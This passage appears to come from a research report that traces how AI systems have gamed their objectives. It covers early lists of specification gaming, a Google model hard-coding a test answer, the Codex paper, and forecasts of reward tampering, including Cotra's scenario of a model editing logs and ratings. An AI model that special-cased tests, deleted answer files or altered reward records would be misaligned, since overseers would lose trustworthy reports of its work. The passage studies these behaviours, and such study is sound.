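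The entry that disappeared described an AI system that learned to rate skin lesions as more likely to be malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Krakovna may have removed it because the problem was biased data rather than a faulty objective. Since entries could be removed, the surviving copy is strong but imperfect evidence of what the list never contained.

By late 2018, anyone who followed technology blogs could have read about a program that deleted the answers it was supposed to match. By this report's definition, that was test tampering, recorded three years before the first large code-writing models.

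### The nearest other entries

Several entries resemble one of the four acts without involving a programming task. The entry closest to special-casing is about digital organisms, short computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Charles Ofria was studying how they cope with high mutation rates and wanted to keep them from evolving faster replication. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

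Replication rates stayed constant for a while, as intended, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator. Outside the test, the organisms replicated quickly.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This reduced the problem but didn't end it. Performing certain tasks made the organisms replicate faster, and they evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time. An organism that did such a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and could still benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its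 ancestors.

Like the organisms, a program that returns True only for 2 and 4 contains a rule that applies only to the test inputs. Random inputs would expose the program fairly soon, but the organisms got around even those. Another important difference is that the organisms hid an ability they had, whereas the program appears to have one it lacks. The entry is therefore better evidence that optimisation can produce test-specific behaviour than that a system would fake correct answers.

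The "timing attack" entry describes a genetic algorithm that was meant to classify images. It inferred the correct labels from the images' locations on a hard drive, which affected how long they took to read. The nearest equivalent in programming is code that looks up the answers in the test file. The spreadsheet's only source for this case is a 2013 comment on the website Hacker News.

In two entries, AI players benefited from causing a crash. In 1997 a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One player was an evolved neural network that could choose squares extremely far away. When it did, the opposing programs expanded their internal boards to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. In the 2008 entry, the evolutionary process eliminated AI players that lost a strategy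 game, and some players evolved ways to crash the game. Both entries resemble the case in which GenProg broke the PHP interpreter, because each time a crash produced a better result than an honest attempt would have.

Eurisko came closest to altering its own score. Douglas Lenat's program invented rules of thumb, called heuristics, and gave each a number for its worth. Lenat noticed that the worth of one new heuristic kept climbing, although it did nothing useful. According to Armstrong's list, the heuristic searched for the most valuable new concepts and recorded itself as their creator. According to Branwen, Lenat responded to such heuristics by making the core of the program unmodifiable. The heuristic tampered with the scoring records, and Lenat's remedy resembles putting test files where a coding agent cannot change them. The Boing Boing article also quoted the Eurisko and timing-attack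 entries, so both were public in 2018.

### No language model that writes code

None of the 62 entries describes a language model writing a program. Only one involves a language model, and it is a doubtful case of gaming. In 2019, OpenAI researchers were training a model to write English text that people would rate highly. A change to their code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text people would like least. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the same mistake also reversed the sign of a penalty that kept the model close to natural language, and the output remained fluent.

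A sign error in the developers' code inverted the objective, and the model learned to produce obscenities. It did so by pursuing that objective in the ordinary way, without exploiting a loophole. The run started while the developers were asleep, so the error went unnoticed overnight. Any lesson about code in this case comes from the developers' mistake rather than the model's behavior.

Branwen's list has another text example that is not in the spreadsheet. Researchers at Salesforce trained a system to summarise articles with only one objective, a high score on ROUGE, which counts phrases that match a reference text. The summaries were largely unreadable, and the researchers had to add a second objective. This example is closer to a coding model's situation because ROUGE automatically compares the output with a reference answer. But a summary that shares phrases with the reference is still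 an attempt at the task, however bad, and nobody suggested that the system had stored the answers.

### What the compilers expected

The compilers wrote mostly about the present. Olsson told Simonite that "Today's algorithms do what you say, not what you meant". Armstrong's *The many ways AIs behave badly*, which introduced the evolution paper to forum readers, stressed that these were things current agents already did, not theoretical arguments about a future superintelligence. Both remarks were comments on recorded cases rather than forecasts.

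The discussion under Armstrong's first list went a little further. One reader gave a general warning that agents would always find a way to cheat, since nobody can detect every loophole in advance. Another replied that designers need only make cheating harder than doing the work. A third observed that perverse incentives also exist in software development, and linked to an article called "The Defect Black Market". Readers were then discussing people who game official targets, such as builders bidding for public contracts and breeders who raised cobras to collect a bounty, so the third reader was adding human programmers to the examples, not making a prediction about software that writes software.

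Krakovna's announcement in April 2018 offered the list as a resource for research and discussion and contained no forecast. Readers mainly responded that the list was useful in arguments. Krakovna later explained why a long list persuades people better than a single example. People who see one case tend to answer that the designer could simply close the loophole, and that answer is much less convincing when there are 50 cases.

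Another of Krakovna's remarks from that time is more relevant to coding agents. When the list had about 50 entries, Krakovna wrote that there were still no real examples of an agent gaining control of its reward channel, probably because agents then could take too few kinds of action. The table supports this for reinforcement learning, where the row for test set-ups, scoring records and hardware has no entries. The remark is less accurate for other systems, since Eurisko's heuristic changed the records that determined its worth and a GenProg variant deleted the files that determined its score.

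If narrow choices prevented such cases, as the explanation holds, agents with wider choices should produce them. A coding agent that can edit any file in a project has much wider choices than one that presses the buttons of an Atari game. But Krakovna did not draw that conclusion in print, and the remark mentions neither programming nor tests. It is at most a general warning, although Krakovna correctly identified the limit on agents' choices, which later loosened.

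Lehman and colleagues gave only general advice. They warned anyone who uses digital evolution to expect one mistake after another in their specifications, and thought this warning mattered most where safety is at stake. They also thought that experience with evolution could help AI researchers design safer reward functions.

In a 2020 DeepMind post, Krakovna and colleagues gave a reason to expect specification gaming to grow. They argued that a very good algorithm can exploit a slight mistake in a specification by an intricate route that a weaker algorithm would never find, so the weaker one may end up closer to what the designer intended. Specifications therefore have to improve as algorithms do.

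They also answered the objection that simulator bugs are irrelevant to the real world. They wrote that the underlying fault is a false assumption by the designer, and that such assumptions are common in the real world too. For example, the designers of a traffic management system might assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, and a sufficiently clever agent could discover one. They added that designers commonly assume an agent cannot affect the specification of its own task. This is true in a sealed simulator but not outside it, where the reward function may be a file on a computer.

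That passage contains all the parts of a forecast about test tampering: capable agents, flawed software, and an objective the agent can reach and change. A reader who had also seen the GenProg entry could have combined them. But the passage's example is about traffic, so it is still a general warning, though the most specific one any of the compilers published.

Branwen similarly argues that when the reward function is wrong, a better algorithm is more useless or dangerous, because reward hacking grows with the strength of the algorithm and may appear abruptly. This warning is also general, and it is hard to date because Branwen has revised the page over many years. The current text is from 2026, so Branwen might have written the warning after coding models had started to game their tests.

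### The lists as evidence

The lists weren't designed to measure how often AI systems game their objectives, and they can't be used that way because they leave out the systems that did what their designers wanted. Sixty-two cases would be a rate of 62% if researchers had trained 100 systems in the relevant period, but about 0.06% if they had trained 100,000. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, could report a failure rate because they checked every patch behind GenProg's published results.

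The 62 entries are also less varied than their number suggests. Three come from a single 1994 paper by Karl Sims on simulated creatures, and another three from a single 2018 study of Atari games. Some of the evidence is weak. The story of a robot vacuum cleaner that drove backwards to avoid its bumper sensors comes from a tweet. Branwen quotes three stories from the researcher Alex Irpan, who heard them from colleagues and had not seen video of any of them.

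At least one entry is probably wrong. It describes the AI in the game Elite Dangerous crafting impossibly powerful weapons. A commenter on Armstrong's list found an explanation by one of the game's programmers. The cause was a networking bug that mixed up the properties of different weapons, and there was no sign that the AI had learned to exploit it. The case remained in the spreadsheet.

Other biases made gaming look rarer than it was. Lehman and colleagues point out that scientific papers normally report the final, successful experiment as if it had been the only one. A researcher whose system exploits a bug fixes the bug and starts again, and the incident is at most retold as a funny story at a conference. Lehman and colleagues believe that the most common surprise in their field is probably that researchers select for something other than what they intended. They suggest surveying practitioners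 to find out how often such surprises occur, but the paper gives no figures.

The stories that survived tended to be entertaining. Lehman and colleagues called their selection a "greatest hits" collection, and Krakovna thought the spreadsheet was popular partly because it was fun to read. The preference for entertaining stories may have made special-casing in particular less likely to be recorded, because a program that returns stored answers to known questions is a duller story than a robot that throws a pancake as high as it can to keep it off the floor. Krakovna's rule against merely poor solutions could have had a similar effect, because a program that fits its tests and fails elsewhere often looks like an ordinary mistake.

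Lehman and colleagues also warned readers about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. They asked for sympathy towards researchers whose experiments had gone wrong in ways that seem obvious afterwards. The same caution applies to the deleted answer file. It stands out now because coding agents later did similar things, but in 2018 it was one of dozens of entries, and nothing in the spreadsheet marked it as more likely to recur than the pancake entry.

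## 2021: the first large code-writing models and a hard-coded answer

The gap in the lists began to matter in the summer of 2021, when two companies published detailed studies of language models that write programs. OpenAI introduced Codex in July. In August, Google researchers reported that a language model had written a test's expected answer into a program.

### A function that recognised one number

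In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), Jacob Austin, Augustus Odena and colleagues at Google measured how well language models could write short Python programs. The models ranged from 244 million to 137 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers had crowd workers write 974 problems that a beginner could solve, each with a short description, a reference solution and three tests. The reference solutions average seven lines.

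Each problem had three tests, written as assertions, which are lines of code that require the function to return a particular value for a particular input. The researchers put all three in the prompt and told the model that its code should pass them, so the model was given every test used for scoring. They drew 80 programs for each problem and counted the problem as solved if any program passed all three tests.

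One problem asked for a function that checks whether a number is a Woodall number, meaning a number of the form k × 2^k − 1, where k is a positive whole number. The first four are 1, 7, 23 and 63. Only one of the problem's three assertions used a Woodall number, 383. The model wrote a function that returned True for 383 and False for everything else, and this function passed all three assertions. Austin and colleagues called this "somewhat alarming".

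The function is correct for 994 of the integers from 1 to 1,000 and wrong for six, all of them Woodall numbers. A function that always returns False is correct for 993, but it fails the assertion about 383. Testing one more number chosen at random from that range would expose the hard-coded answer only about six times in a thousand, so a tester would have to choose another Woodall number on purpose to expose it reliably.

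This is the simplest form of special-casing. Readers were discussing the paper online by 18 August 2021, so a later statement that language models would hard-code answers is not a forecast. Someone could still forecast the other three acts, because Google's model had not performed them.

### Solutions that passed because the tests were weak

Austin and colleagues also found wrong solutions that didn't involve hard-coding. Suppose a function should remove the first and last occurrence of a letter from a word, and every test uses a word in which the letter occurs exactly twice. A program that removes every occurrence will pass. It implements a mistaken or simplified version of the task, but its code doesn't refer to the tested words.

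To estimate how common such solutions were, the researchers wrote harder assertions for a sample of 50 problems. The model solved 33 of the 50 with the normal assertions and 29 with the harder ones, so about 12% of the solutions that passed the normal assertions (4 of 33) were wrong. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 27%.

The 12% covers any solution that the harder assertions exposed as wrong, whatever the reason, so it is not a rate of special-casing. The Woodall function was a rare case of special-casing, and the researchers could recognise it only by reading the code.

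### Why a model would hard-code without a reward

GenProg's search kept a destructive edit if the edit raised the score. Google's models, by contrast, were never rewarded for passing tests during training. They learned to predict the next piece of text, mostly from ordinary web pages, some of which contained code. For some experiments, the researchers also fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 374 of the problems with their reference solutions.

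Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex, that the model is better described as "trying" to continue its prompt than as trying to help the user. They therefore expected it to follow confused code with more confused code, and to introduce flaws at some rate even after a fairly good prompt. Their printed samples show how closely it imitated people's habits. When they asked for a function to identify prime numbers, one attempt was just a reminder to implement the function later. A related model, trained to write descriptions of code, wrote "I just found this function online".

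Ordinary code also often compares an input with a particular number. One of Codex's correct prime-number functions begins by returning False for anything below 2 and True for 2. Programmers also write tables of stored answers, and temporary functions that return a fixed value until the real code is ready. A model trained on enough of this code could continue a prompt containing 383 with a comparison to 383, without representing a score. The term "Woodall number" is also obscure. If the model had not learned what it meant, the assertions were the best evidence it had of what the function should do.

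Another sample in the Codex paper shows a model hard-coding a table of answers when it had no test to target. The task was to count the even and odd palindromes (numbers that read the same backwards) from 1 to n, and one attempt began to list answers for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Its entry for 3 did not match the answer given in the prompt, so the table was a bad way to solve the problem rather than a case of special-casing.

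Another experiment by Austin and colleagues fits this explanation. They gave the largest model a correct program and asked it to predict the program's output for a given input. Even after fine-tuning for this task, it was right only 21% of the time. Adding example tests to the prompt raised the figure to 27%. The model did best when the prompt included both the tests and the problem description, which together helped it more than the code did. This suggests that it relied heavily on patterns in the examples.

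Test results did matter after the model had finished writing, since both teams drew many programs and looked for one that passed. Chen and colleagues measured success by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples passes. If n samples are available and c of them pass, the estimate for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. They drew 200 samples per problem. Suppose that two of the 200 pass and that both hard-code the answers. Then pass@1 is 1%, but pass@100 is

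1 − (100 × 99) / (200 × 199) ≈ 75%.

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that a rare hard-coded program turns up and counts as a success, even though the model is no more inclined to hard-code. OpenAI's test problems left fewer opportunities for this than Google's, because the only examples in the prompt were those in the problem's description, and the grading tests usually covered cases beyond those examples.

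OpenAI also used tests to filter the training problems for Codex-S, a version fine-tuned on short, self-contained functions. The researchers collected about 50,000 problems, had Codex attempt each one 100 times, and discarded any problem that no attempt passed. They trained the model on the reference solutions, not on its own passing attempts, so an attempt that gamed the tests could at most have kept a bad problem in the training set.

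### Whether to call it reward hacking

On the narrowest definitions, the Woodall function was not reward hacking, because Google's model had no reinforcement-learning reward to exploit. In *steve2152's Shortform*, a series of brief posts, Steven Byrnes defined the term in 2025 as getting a high reinforcement-learning reward by strategies that the people who set up the reward did not want. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes a similar usage, in which reward hacking is a relation between a model, the reward that trained it and the reward its designers wanted, so nobody can diagnose it without knowing how training worked.

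A wider definition would include scores used only for evaluation. The argument for it is that the behaviour looks the same whether or not anyone trains on the score. Someone who builds a set of graded programming tasks can see that a model earned a high grade in an unwanted way, and it would be odd if they had to ask how others later used the grades before naming the problem. The wider definition covers the Woodall function. "Specification gaming" is the more natural name for this case, since the three assertions were a literal specification and the function met it.

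It is less clear that the model could have done better. To separate misalignment from incompetence, Chen and colleagues proposed calling a model misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can tell when the user wants A and when B. The Woodall result alone does not show that Google's model could have written a correct function. If it could not, the comparison with 383 may have been the best it could do with three examples. The function is still special-casing, because that depends on what the code does, but the case is weak evidence that language models would pass up a correct solution in order to exploit a test.

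### What the Codex paper warned of

OpenAI trained Codex, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. A related version powered GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of 164 new problems with one attempt at each. The problems had an average of 7.7 unit tests each. Jan Leike co-wrote both the Codex paper and, with Krakovna, DeepMind's 2020 post on specification gaming, so at least one person on the project knew the catalogue well.

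Chen and colleagues had a good reason to grade programs with tests. They found that the usual alternative, measuring how closely a program's text resembled a reference solution, often scored wrong programs higher than correct ones. They also knew that tests had failed before. Their review of earlier work noted that some researchers who trained models to fix bugs had avoided tests because a 2015 study by Qi and colleagues found that most of GenProg's patches were wrong. They added that human developers often write tests with limited but targeted coverage, which "does not always work well against an algorithm".

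That sentence applies the lesson from program repair to evaluating language models, which none of the lists had done. But it is about judging whether programs are correct. Chen and colleagues did not say that a code-writing model would hard-code answers or interfere with its tests.

Their own results gave them little reason to worry about this. On APPS, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, they generated 1,000 programs per problem, and at least one was fully correct for 25.0% of the introductory problems. When they picked one at random from the programs that passed the three example tests in the problem's description, it was correct for 22.8%. Passing the examples was therefore a fairly reliable sign of a correct program when the 1,000 included one. The figures do not show how many wrong programs passed the examples on the remaining problems.

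Chen and colleagues paid more attention to a different failure, in which Codex wrote worse code after seeing buggy examples. They placed three solved problems before each new one, and the solutions were either all correct or all subtly buggy. Telling Codex to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap between the two conditions, which was wider for larger models. They concluded that Codex could write better code than it did, and that further scaling would probably not fix this and might make it worse.

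They then wrote that a highly capable but misaligned model trained on user approval might produce obfuscated code that looked good even on careful inspection but did something undesirable or harmful. This warning is much more specific than those that came with the lists, because it concerns programs and a particular training signal. But that signal is a person's approval, and the predicted behavior is deceiving that person, so it resembles the robot hand that only appeared to hold an object more than it resembles any of the four ways to game a test suite.

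Tests come up again in an appendix on possible remedies. One proposed remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and training favours the ones they prefer. People find it hard to judge whether code is correct, so Chen and colleagues suggested giving the judges automated testing and formal verification tools. These tools might help provide a "correct reward signal" for reinforcement learning, or for expert iteration, which trains a model on the best of its own outputs.

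The appendix presents testing as part of the remedy for misalignment and does not mention that a model might learn to exploit the tests, which would make testing a new source of misalignment. A reader could have inferred this risk from the paper's own arguments that limited tests can fail against an algorithm and that misalignment is likely to worsen as models improve. Both problems would apply if tests became part of the reward. The proposal was more careful than rewarding every program that passes, because the tools were meant to assist human judges and formal verification can cover inputs that no test includes. The word "correct" may also reflect some awareness that a reward can be wrong.

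### How readers in 2021 reacted

Both papers reached people who knew the catalogue. In July, Rohin Shah summarised the Codex paper in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research. Shah was a DeepMind researcher who later wrote with Krakovna about goal misgeneralisation. He described the experiment with buggy examples in detail and praised it for showing a model that "knows" how to do what people want but is not "motivated" to do it. His summary left out the remark about test suites and the proposal for a reward signal, neither of which was a main result.

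In the comments, one reader objected that Codex was doing exactly what it had been trained to do, which was to produce the most likely continuation. Shah answered that the same defence would apply to the agents in the known examples of misspecified rewards, since they too had optimised what their designers gave them. The reader accepted that every case in "Victoria's doc" (Krakovna's spreadsheet) was misalignment, but argued that nearly all of them were subtle or exploited bugs that a person would have missed, whereas anyone who understood Codex would expect it to follow buggy code with more buggy code.

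This exchange connected a code-writing model with the catalogue, but only to discuss imitated bugs, and neither person mentioned tests. The Woodall function would have fit the spreadsheet better.

Shah covered the Google paper in a later issue, in about September. The summary listed the Woodall case fifth of seven findings and described it as a rare instance of a model overfitting to its test cases. It gave the 12% estimate separately. Shah's own comments were about other results, such as the benefit of human feedback and the surprising effects of fine-tuning. The readers who replied debated whether the models understood code and what a much larger one would cost.

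The discussion of *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* on the technology forum Hacker News was mostly about whether larger models would keep improving. One commenter asked how anyone could know that the method worked on problems outside the paper's own dataset. Another, apparently one of the paper's authors, said that even a far larger model would need its samples processed in some way to get the right answers. None of the comments preserved in a mirror of the thread mentions the hard-coded function.

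Nobody in these discussions connected the Woodall case with the catalogue. Anyone could have submitted it through the spreadsheet's public form, but *Specification Gaming Examples*, the later surviving copy, has no entry for it. The word "overfitting" may have made the connection harder to see, since it made the function sound like a routine machine-learning fault.

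## Did anyone print a forecast before the behaviour was seen?

While the lists were growing, other AI safety researchers began publishing long papers in 2016 that warned how systems might exploit their rewards. A few of those papers discussed software that writes software. The thirteen texts below date from 2016 to 2023, and none of their passages on gaming is an explicit forecast that code-writing models would special-case their tests or tamper with them. Several come close, but most of these fall short because their authors expected the reward to come from people's judgements, not from a test suite.

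To count as a forecast, a prediction of special-casing must predate the Woodall function of August 2021. Forecasters could still predict the other three acts for some time after that.

### Warnings from before August 2021

Dario Amodei and colleagues helped make reward hacking a standard research topic with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They begin with an agent that finds a buffer overflow, a type of memory bug, in its reward function and uses it to get an extremely high reward. They then list general causes of such behaviour. One is that designers often have to reward a partial measure of success. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes. Another is that some physical device has to compute the reward, so an agent with a wide enough choice of actions could interfere with it. A program that plays board games might tamper with the sensor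 that counts the score.

An agent can special-case its tests if they measure only part of the task, and can tamper with them if it has access to whatever determines its reward. Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, because a more complex agent has more strategies to try and is more likely to find one that works.

Some of the remedies in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also apply to coding agents. The paper suggests isolating the agent from its reward signal in a sandbox, and preventing it from learning how its reward is generated, which it calls "cross-validation for agents". Held-out tests do something similar. The paper also considers capping the reward, but notes that a cap would not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. A test suite already has a cap, since no program can do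 better than pass every test, and a program that special-cases the tests reaches it. However, the passage does not discuss systems that write programs, and it mentions testing only as a way to make the agent's own software more reliable.

Two years later, the DeepMind paper *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) named software engineering as one of the complex tasks that machine learning should eventually take on. It proposed training a second model to predict people's feedback on an agent's behaviour, and using those predictions as the agent's reward.

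"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) divides reward hacking into two problems. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in what the reward function values. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward, for example by altering the users' feedback, the reward model's code or the place in memory that holds the reward. The paper suggests that a more accurate reward should reduce gaming, but that tampering might require more secure software and hardware.

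This division suits coding agents well. Special-casing is reward gaming, and adding tests makes it harder. Deleting tests, overwriting them and faking a successful run are reward tampering, and adding tests helps little if the agent can delete those too. Anyone who had applied the division to a test suite in 2018 would have predicted all four behaviours.

Leike and colleagues wrote that tasks such as software engineering do not come with a reward function, so the objective has to come from the user's intentions. They later used code as an example of work that people cannot judge unaided, and proposed that other AI systems help them. But programming often does come with a ready-made score, and GenProg had been using one since 2009. The paper warned about agents that fool a model of human preferences, but not about agents that fool a test suite.

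The paper by Leike and colleagues also played down tampering. It gave the example of Super Mario World, where an unusual sequence of moves can make the console run arbitrary code, so an agent could in theory raise its own score. The paper called existing examples of this kind somewhat contrived and said that tampering "may or may not be a problem in practice", depending on how carefully people design the software. However, it cited Lehman and colleagues' collection of anecdotes, which includes a GenProg variant that deleted its file of correct answers using only permission to delete a file, without an exotic bug.

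In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, including Krakovna, noted that a reward function is typically a program running on a nearby computer, and that an agent which maximises reward may have an incentive to change the program's source code or output. They thought that the agents of the time mostly could not tamper seriously, but expected the problem to become more common as agents improved. This wording comes from a version dated March 2021, which is still early enough to count as a forecast of any of the four acts.

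Their running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. Its reward is

R = diamonds in the goal area − rocks in the goal area.

An agent that pushes three rocks into the area gets −3, but if it first changes the program so that rocks count in its favour, it gets +3 for the same behaviour.

To work out when an agent has a reason to do this, Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams in which arrows stand for causal influence. An agent has what they call an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it is able to cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. In the diagram, the event must therefore lie on a path that leads from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. For a coding agent, such a path might be

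agent's edit → test file → test result → reward.

The path from editing the test file to the test result exists only if the harness reads its tests from a folder that the agent can edit. Giving the harness its own protected copy removes the path, and with it the incentive to edit the file. The agent could still benefit from hard-coding the answers, because its program still affects the test result. Everitt and colleagues note that a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

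The analysis fits test tampering better than anything else published before the first large coding models, but the paper does not apply it to tests. Its four examples of tampering with a reward function are the Super Mario bug, rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains, and two hypothetical agents that rewrite their rewards. GenProg's deletion of the answer file would have been a real software example, and it had been on Krakovna's list since 2018. The paper also sets reward gaming aside, so it could not have forecast special-casing.

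In March 2021, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind extended the discussion to language models in *Alignment of Language Agents*, which described two cases of language systems gaming their objectives. In one, a summarisation model learned to score highly with a learned reward model, but human raters gave its summaries low marks. In the other, researchers trained programs to negotiate with one another and rewarded only successful deals. The programs developed a language that people could not understand.

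Kenton and colleagues wrote that researchers were "only just beginning to see" this behaviour in language agents, and they called for more examples. The Woodall function provided one five months later, though it would have fallen outside their paper's scope, which was limited to natural language. They also argued that games have a simple automatic signal, such as a win or a loss, but that more complex tasks may not, especially for language agents. Programming is an exception because unit tests provide such a signal.

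### Code without tests: September 2021 to 2023

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, appeared a month after the Woodall result. It uses the term "proxy gaming" for exploiting an imperfect measure, and gives the examples of the boat race and students who take easy courses to raise their average grade. Elsewhere it mentions Volkswagen, which sold cars designed to get around emissions monitoring. The cars' software reduced emissions only when it recognised the conditions of an official test. This amounts to special-casing, although the company's engineers wrote the code and the test was not a unit test.

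Hendrycks and colleagues cited the Volkswagen case alongside Ofria's digital organisms, which played dead when the system measured them, to argue that future AI agents might behave differently when someone is watching. They did not suggest that a model might write software like Volkswagen's, and even if they had, it would have been too late to count as a forecast of special-casing.

In December 2021, Rudner and Toner advised policymakers to ask, for any use of machine learning, what objective the system has and what perverse behaviour that objective could encourage. For a coding model whose objective is to pass tests, these questions lead almost directly to special-casing, but readers have to think of that case themselves. Rudner and Toner also expected engineers to notice the simplest failures well before a system went into use, and worried more about subtle ones that appear only over time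 or at large scale.

A forecast would most likely appear in OpenAI's hazard analysis of July 2022, because its purpose was to list what could go wrong with code-writing models. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) adapted a method from safety engineering. They rated each hazard's severity from 1 (worst) to 4 and its probability from A (most frequent) to E. In one example, Codex receives code with a bug and adds further defects. They rated this hazard 2B (critical and probable), which requires stopping operations and fixing it immediately. With controls such as security tools and better documentation, the rating fell to 2C, which lets senior managers decide whether to accept the risk.

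Khlaaf and colleagues listed one other hazard under alignment, which was code that looks correct but does not do what the user wanted. Hard-coded answers would fit this description, but the entry is about how the code looks to a programmer, and the harm it describes is to beginners' productivity and learning. It does not mention that such code might also pass a test suite. The analysis covered a service that sends suggested code to a user and cannot delete the user's test files, so there was little reason to list tampering as a hazard.

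By August 2022, researchers were proposing to train code-writing models by reinforcement learning, with unit test results as the reward. *RL as code* (2022) contains a sceptical response to one such proposal. It points out that the best reported result was 40% correct programs on the easiest problems with 1,000 guesses at each, compared with about 7% on the first guess. Its main objection is that language models can generate code but can't determine whether it meets a specification.

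The low accuracy that made the method look unpromising was also a reason to expect gaming, such as special-casing, if the method ever caught on. A model that can solve only 7% of its problems legitimately could greatly raise its pass rate with any trick that works on the other 93%.

In September 2022, Skalse and colleagues followed their definition of hackable rewards with a theorem that makes gaming look hard to rule out. If a system may follow any policy, including policies that choose at random, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or one of the two is constant. If an incomplete test suite is treated as such a proxy, it is always open to some exploit. But the theorem can't be used to predict what the exploit will be or whether training will find it. It applies equally to boats and robots, so it is a reason to expect gaming in general, not a forecast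 about tests.

A story in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, comes closer to how companies now train coding models. An AI system writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Programmers compare them in pairs and consider, among other things, whether each has adequate tests. A reward model learns from these comparisons, and reinforcement learning then trains the system to write pull requests that the reward model scores highly.

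The story combines a code-writing model, reinforcement learning and tests, but the system ends up pursuing clicks on "merge", the button that accepts a pull request. At first the best way to get those clicks is to write useful code. Later the system has money to spend, and it bribes people to accept pull requests whose contents no longer matter. The tests are only one of several signs of good work, and the system bribes the people who click the button rather than gaming the tests. It could have done something more modest, since a model that submits its own tests can write ones that its faulty code will pass.

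Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, also wrote about AI systems that build software. They suggested that systems rewarded for popular applications might design addictive interfaces or bias user-feedback metrics. In another example, systems rewarded for scientific discoveries falsify experimental data. This resembles changing the answers in a test file, because both alter the evidence used to judge the system's work. But this example is about science, and the software example is about users rather than tests. The current text is a 2025 revision, so even a sentence about tests would count as a 2022 forecast only if the 2022 version also contained it.

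Ngo and colleagues, like Leike and colleagues, based their analysis on rewards that a model learns from human feedback. The hacker story was also based on such rewards, and the Codex team's own warning mostly was too. This was a reasonable assumption, because human feedback was then the main way to align language models. As a result, most of the imagined exploits were ways to fool, flatter or bribe a person.

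A later survey by Hendrycks and colleagues, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), compares proxy gaming to students who learn to pass school exams without learning the material. The comparison would describe special-casing very well if the students were programs. The survey's example of AI systems that game a proxy is the software that chooses what people see on YouTube and Facebook.

### Cotra's security holes

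The most specific warning about tampering is in Cotra's long essay from July 2022, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. Cotra imagined a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research on a computer. Alex learns by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, including writing software. Its reward for a program depends on how efficiently the program runs, how good its style is, and whether a reviewer, compiler or interpreter finds bugs in it. Cotra added that people might rely entirely on an automatic score for some tasks.

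Cotra argued that, to be useful, Alex must understand the world well, including how companies train models like it. The people who rate its work make mistakes, so a dishonest answer sometimes gets more reward than an honest one, and training strengthens whatever gets more reward. The strategy that does best overall is therefore to look as good as possible to the raters, and to ignore what they want whenever doing so increases the reward. Cotra called this "playing the training game".

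Most of Cotra's examples are about human weaknesses, such as flattery and political bias. *Appendices*, published on Cold Takes, the blog that carried the essay, also describes security holes. Computers record Alex's rewards, so Alex might find a way to bypass its raters. It could edit the log of its actions before anyone reviews it, for instance by correcting its wrong predictions afterwards. Or it could change the rating software so that a click on "thumbs down" is recorded as "thumbs up".

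Changing how a thumbs-down is recorded has almost the same structure as overwriting a test's expected answer, since in both cases the work remains bad and the system changes the record that would have shown it. Cotra also explained that if Alex tried such a trick even once, as an experiment, the reward would strengthen whatever had led Alex to try it, and a later penalty might not undo this.

Cotra considered these tricks more speculative than exploiting human biases, and gave two reasons. People would find them more shocking, so discovery could lead to a large penalty or a major retraining. Opportunities might also be rare, depending on the company's security, and more ordinary ways to raise the reward might be easier. Both reasons make sense for a rating database on a company's servers, but they are weaker for a coding agent, which often has its tests in the same folder as the code and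 permission to edit both.

Cotra's essay leaves out the test suite. Writing software is one of Alex's tasks, and the appendix describes tampering as an attack on the records of human ratings. The compiler and interpreter help determine the reward, but Cotra did not suggest that Alex would attack them or write code merely to satisfy them.

The essay would also have led readers to expect tampering from a much more capable system. Alex can automate scientific research, and Cotra writes in an appendix that the models of 2022 lacked the creativity and awareness of their situation to play the training game. GenProg also lacked both, yet one of its variants deleted its answer file.

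But Cotra also expected ordinary safety training to remove any bad behaviour that people can understand and test for, such as erratically deleting an entire codebase, which would make a product hard to sell. Deleting a test file is easy to understand and check for too, so a careful reader might have concluded that companies would train it out before release.

When the essay appeared on a forum, one reader suggested that reward and intention would diverge only in rare accidents like those in the appendix. Cotra disagreed, saying there would be constant pressure to manipulate. But the manipulation Cotra had in mind was telling raters what they wanted to hear and hiding small flaws in the work. Cotra put more emphasis on the judge's fallibility than on the possibility of editing the record.

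### The texts and their grades

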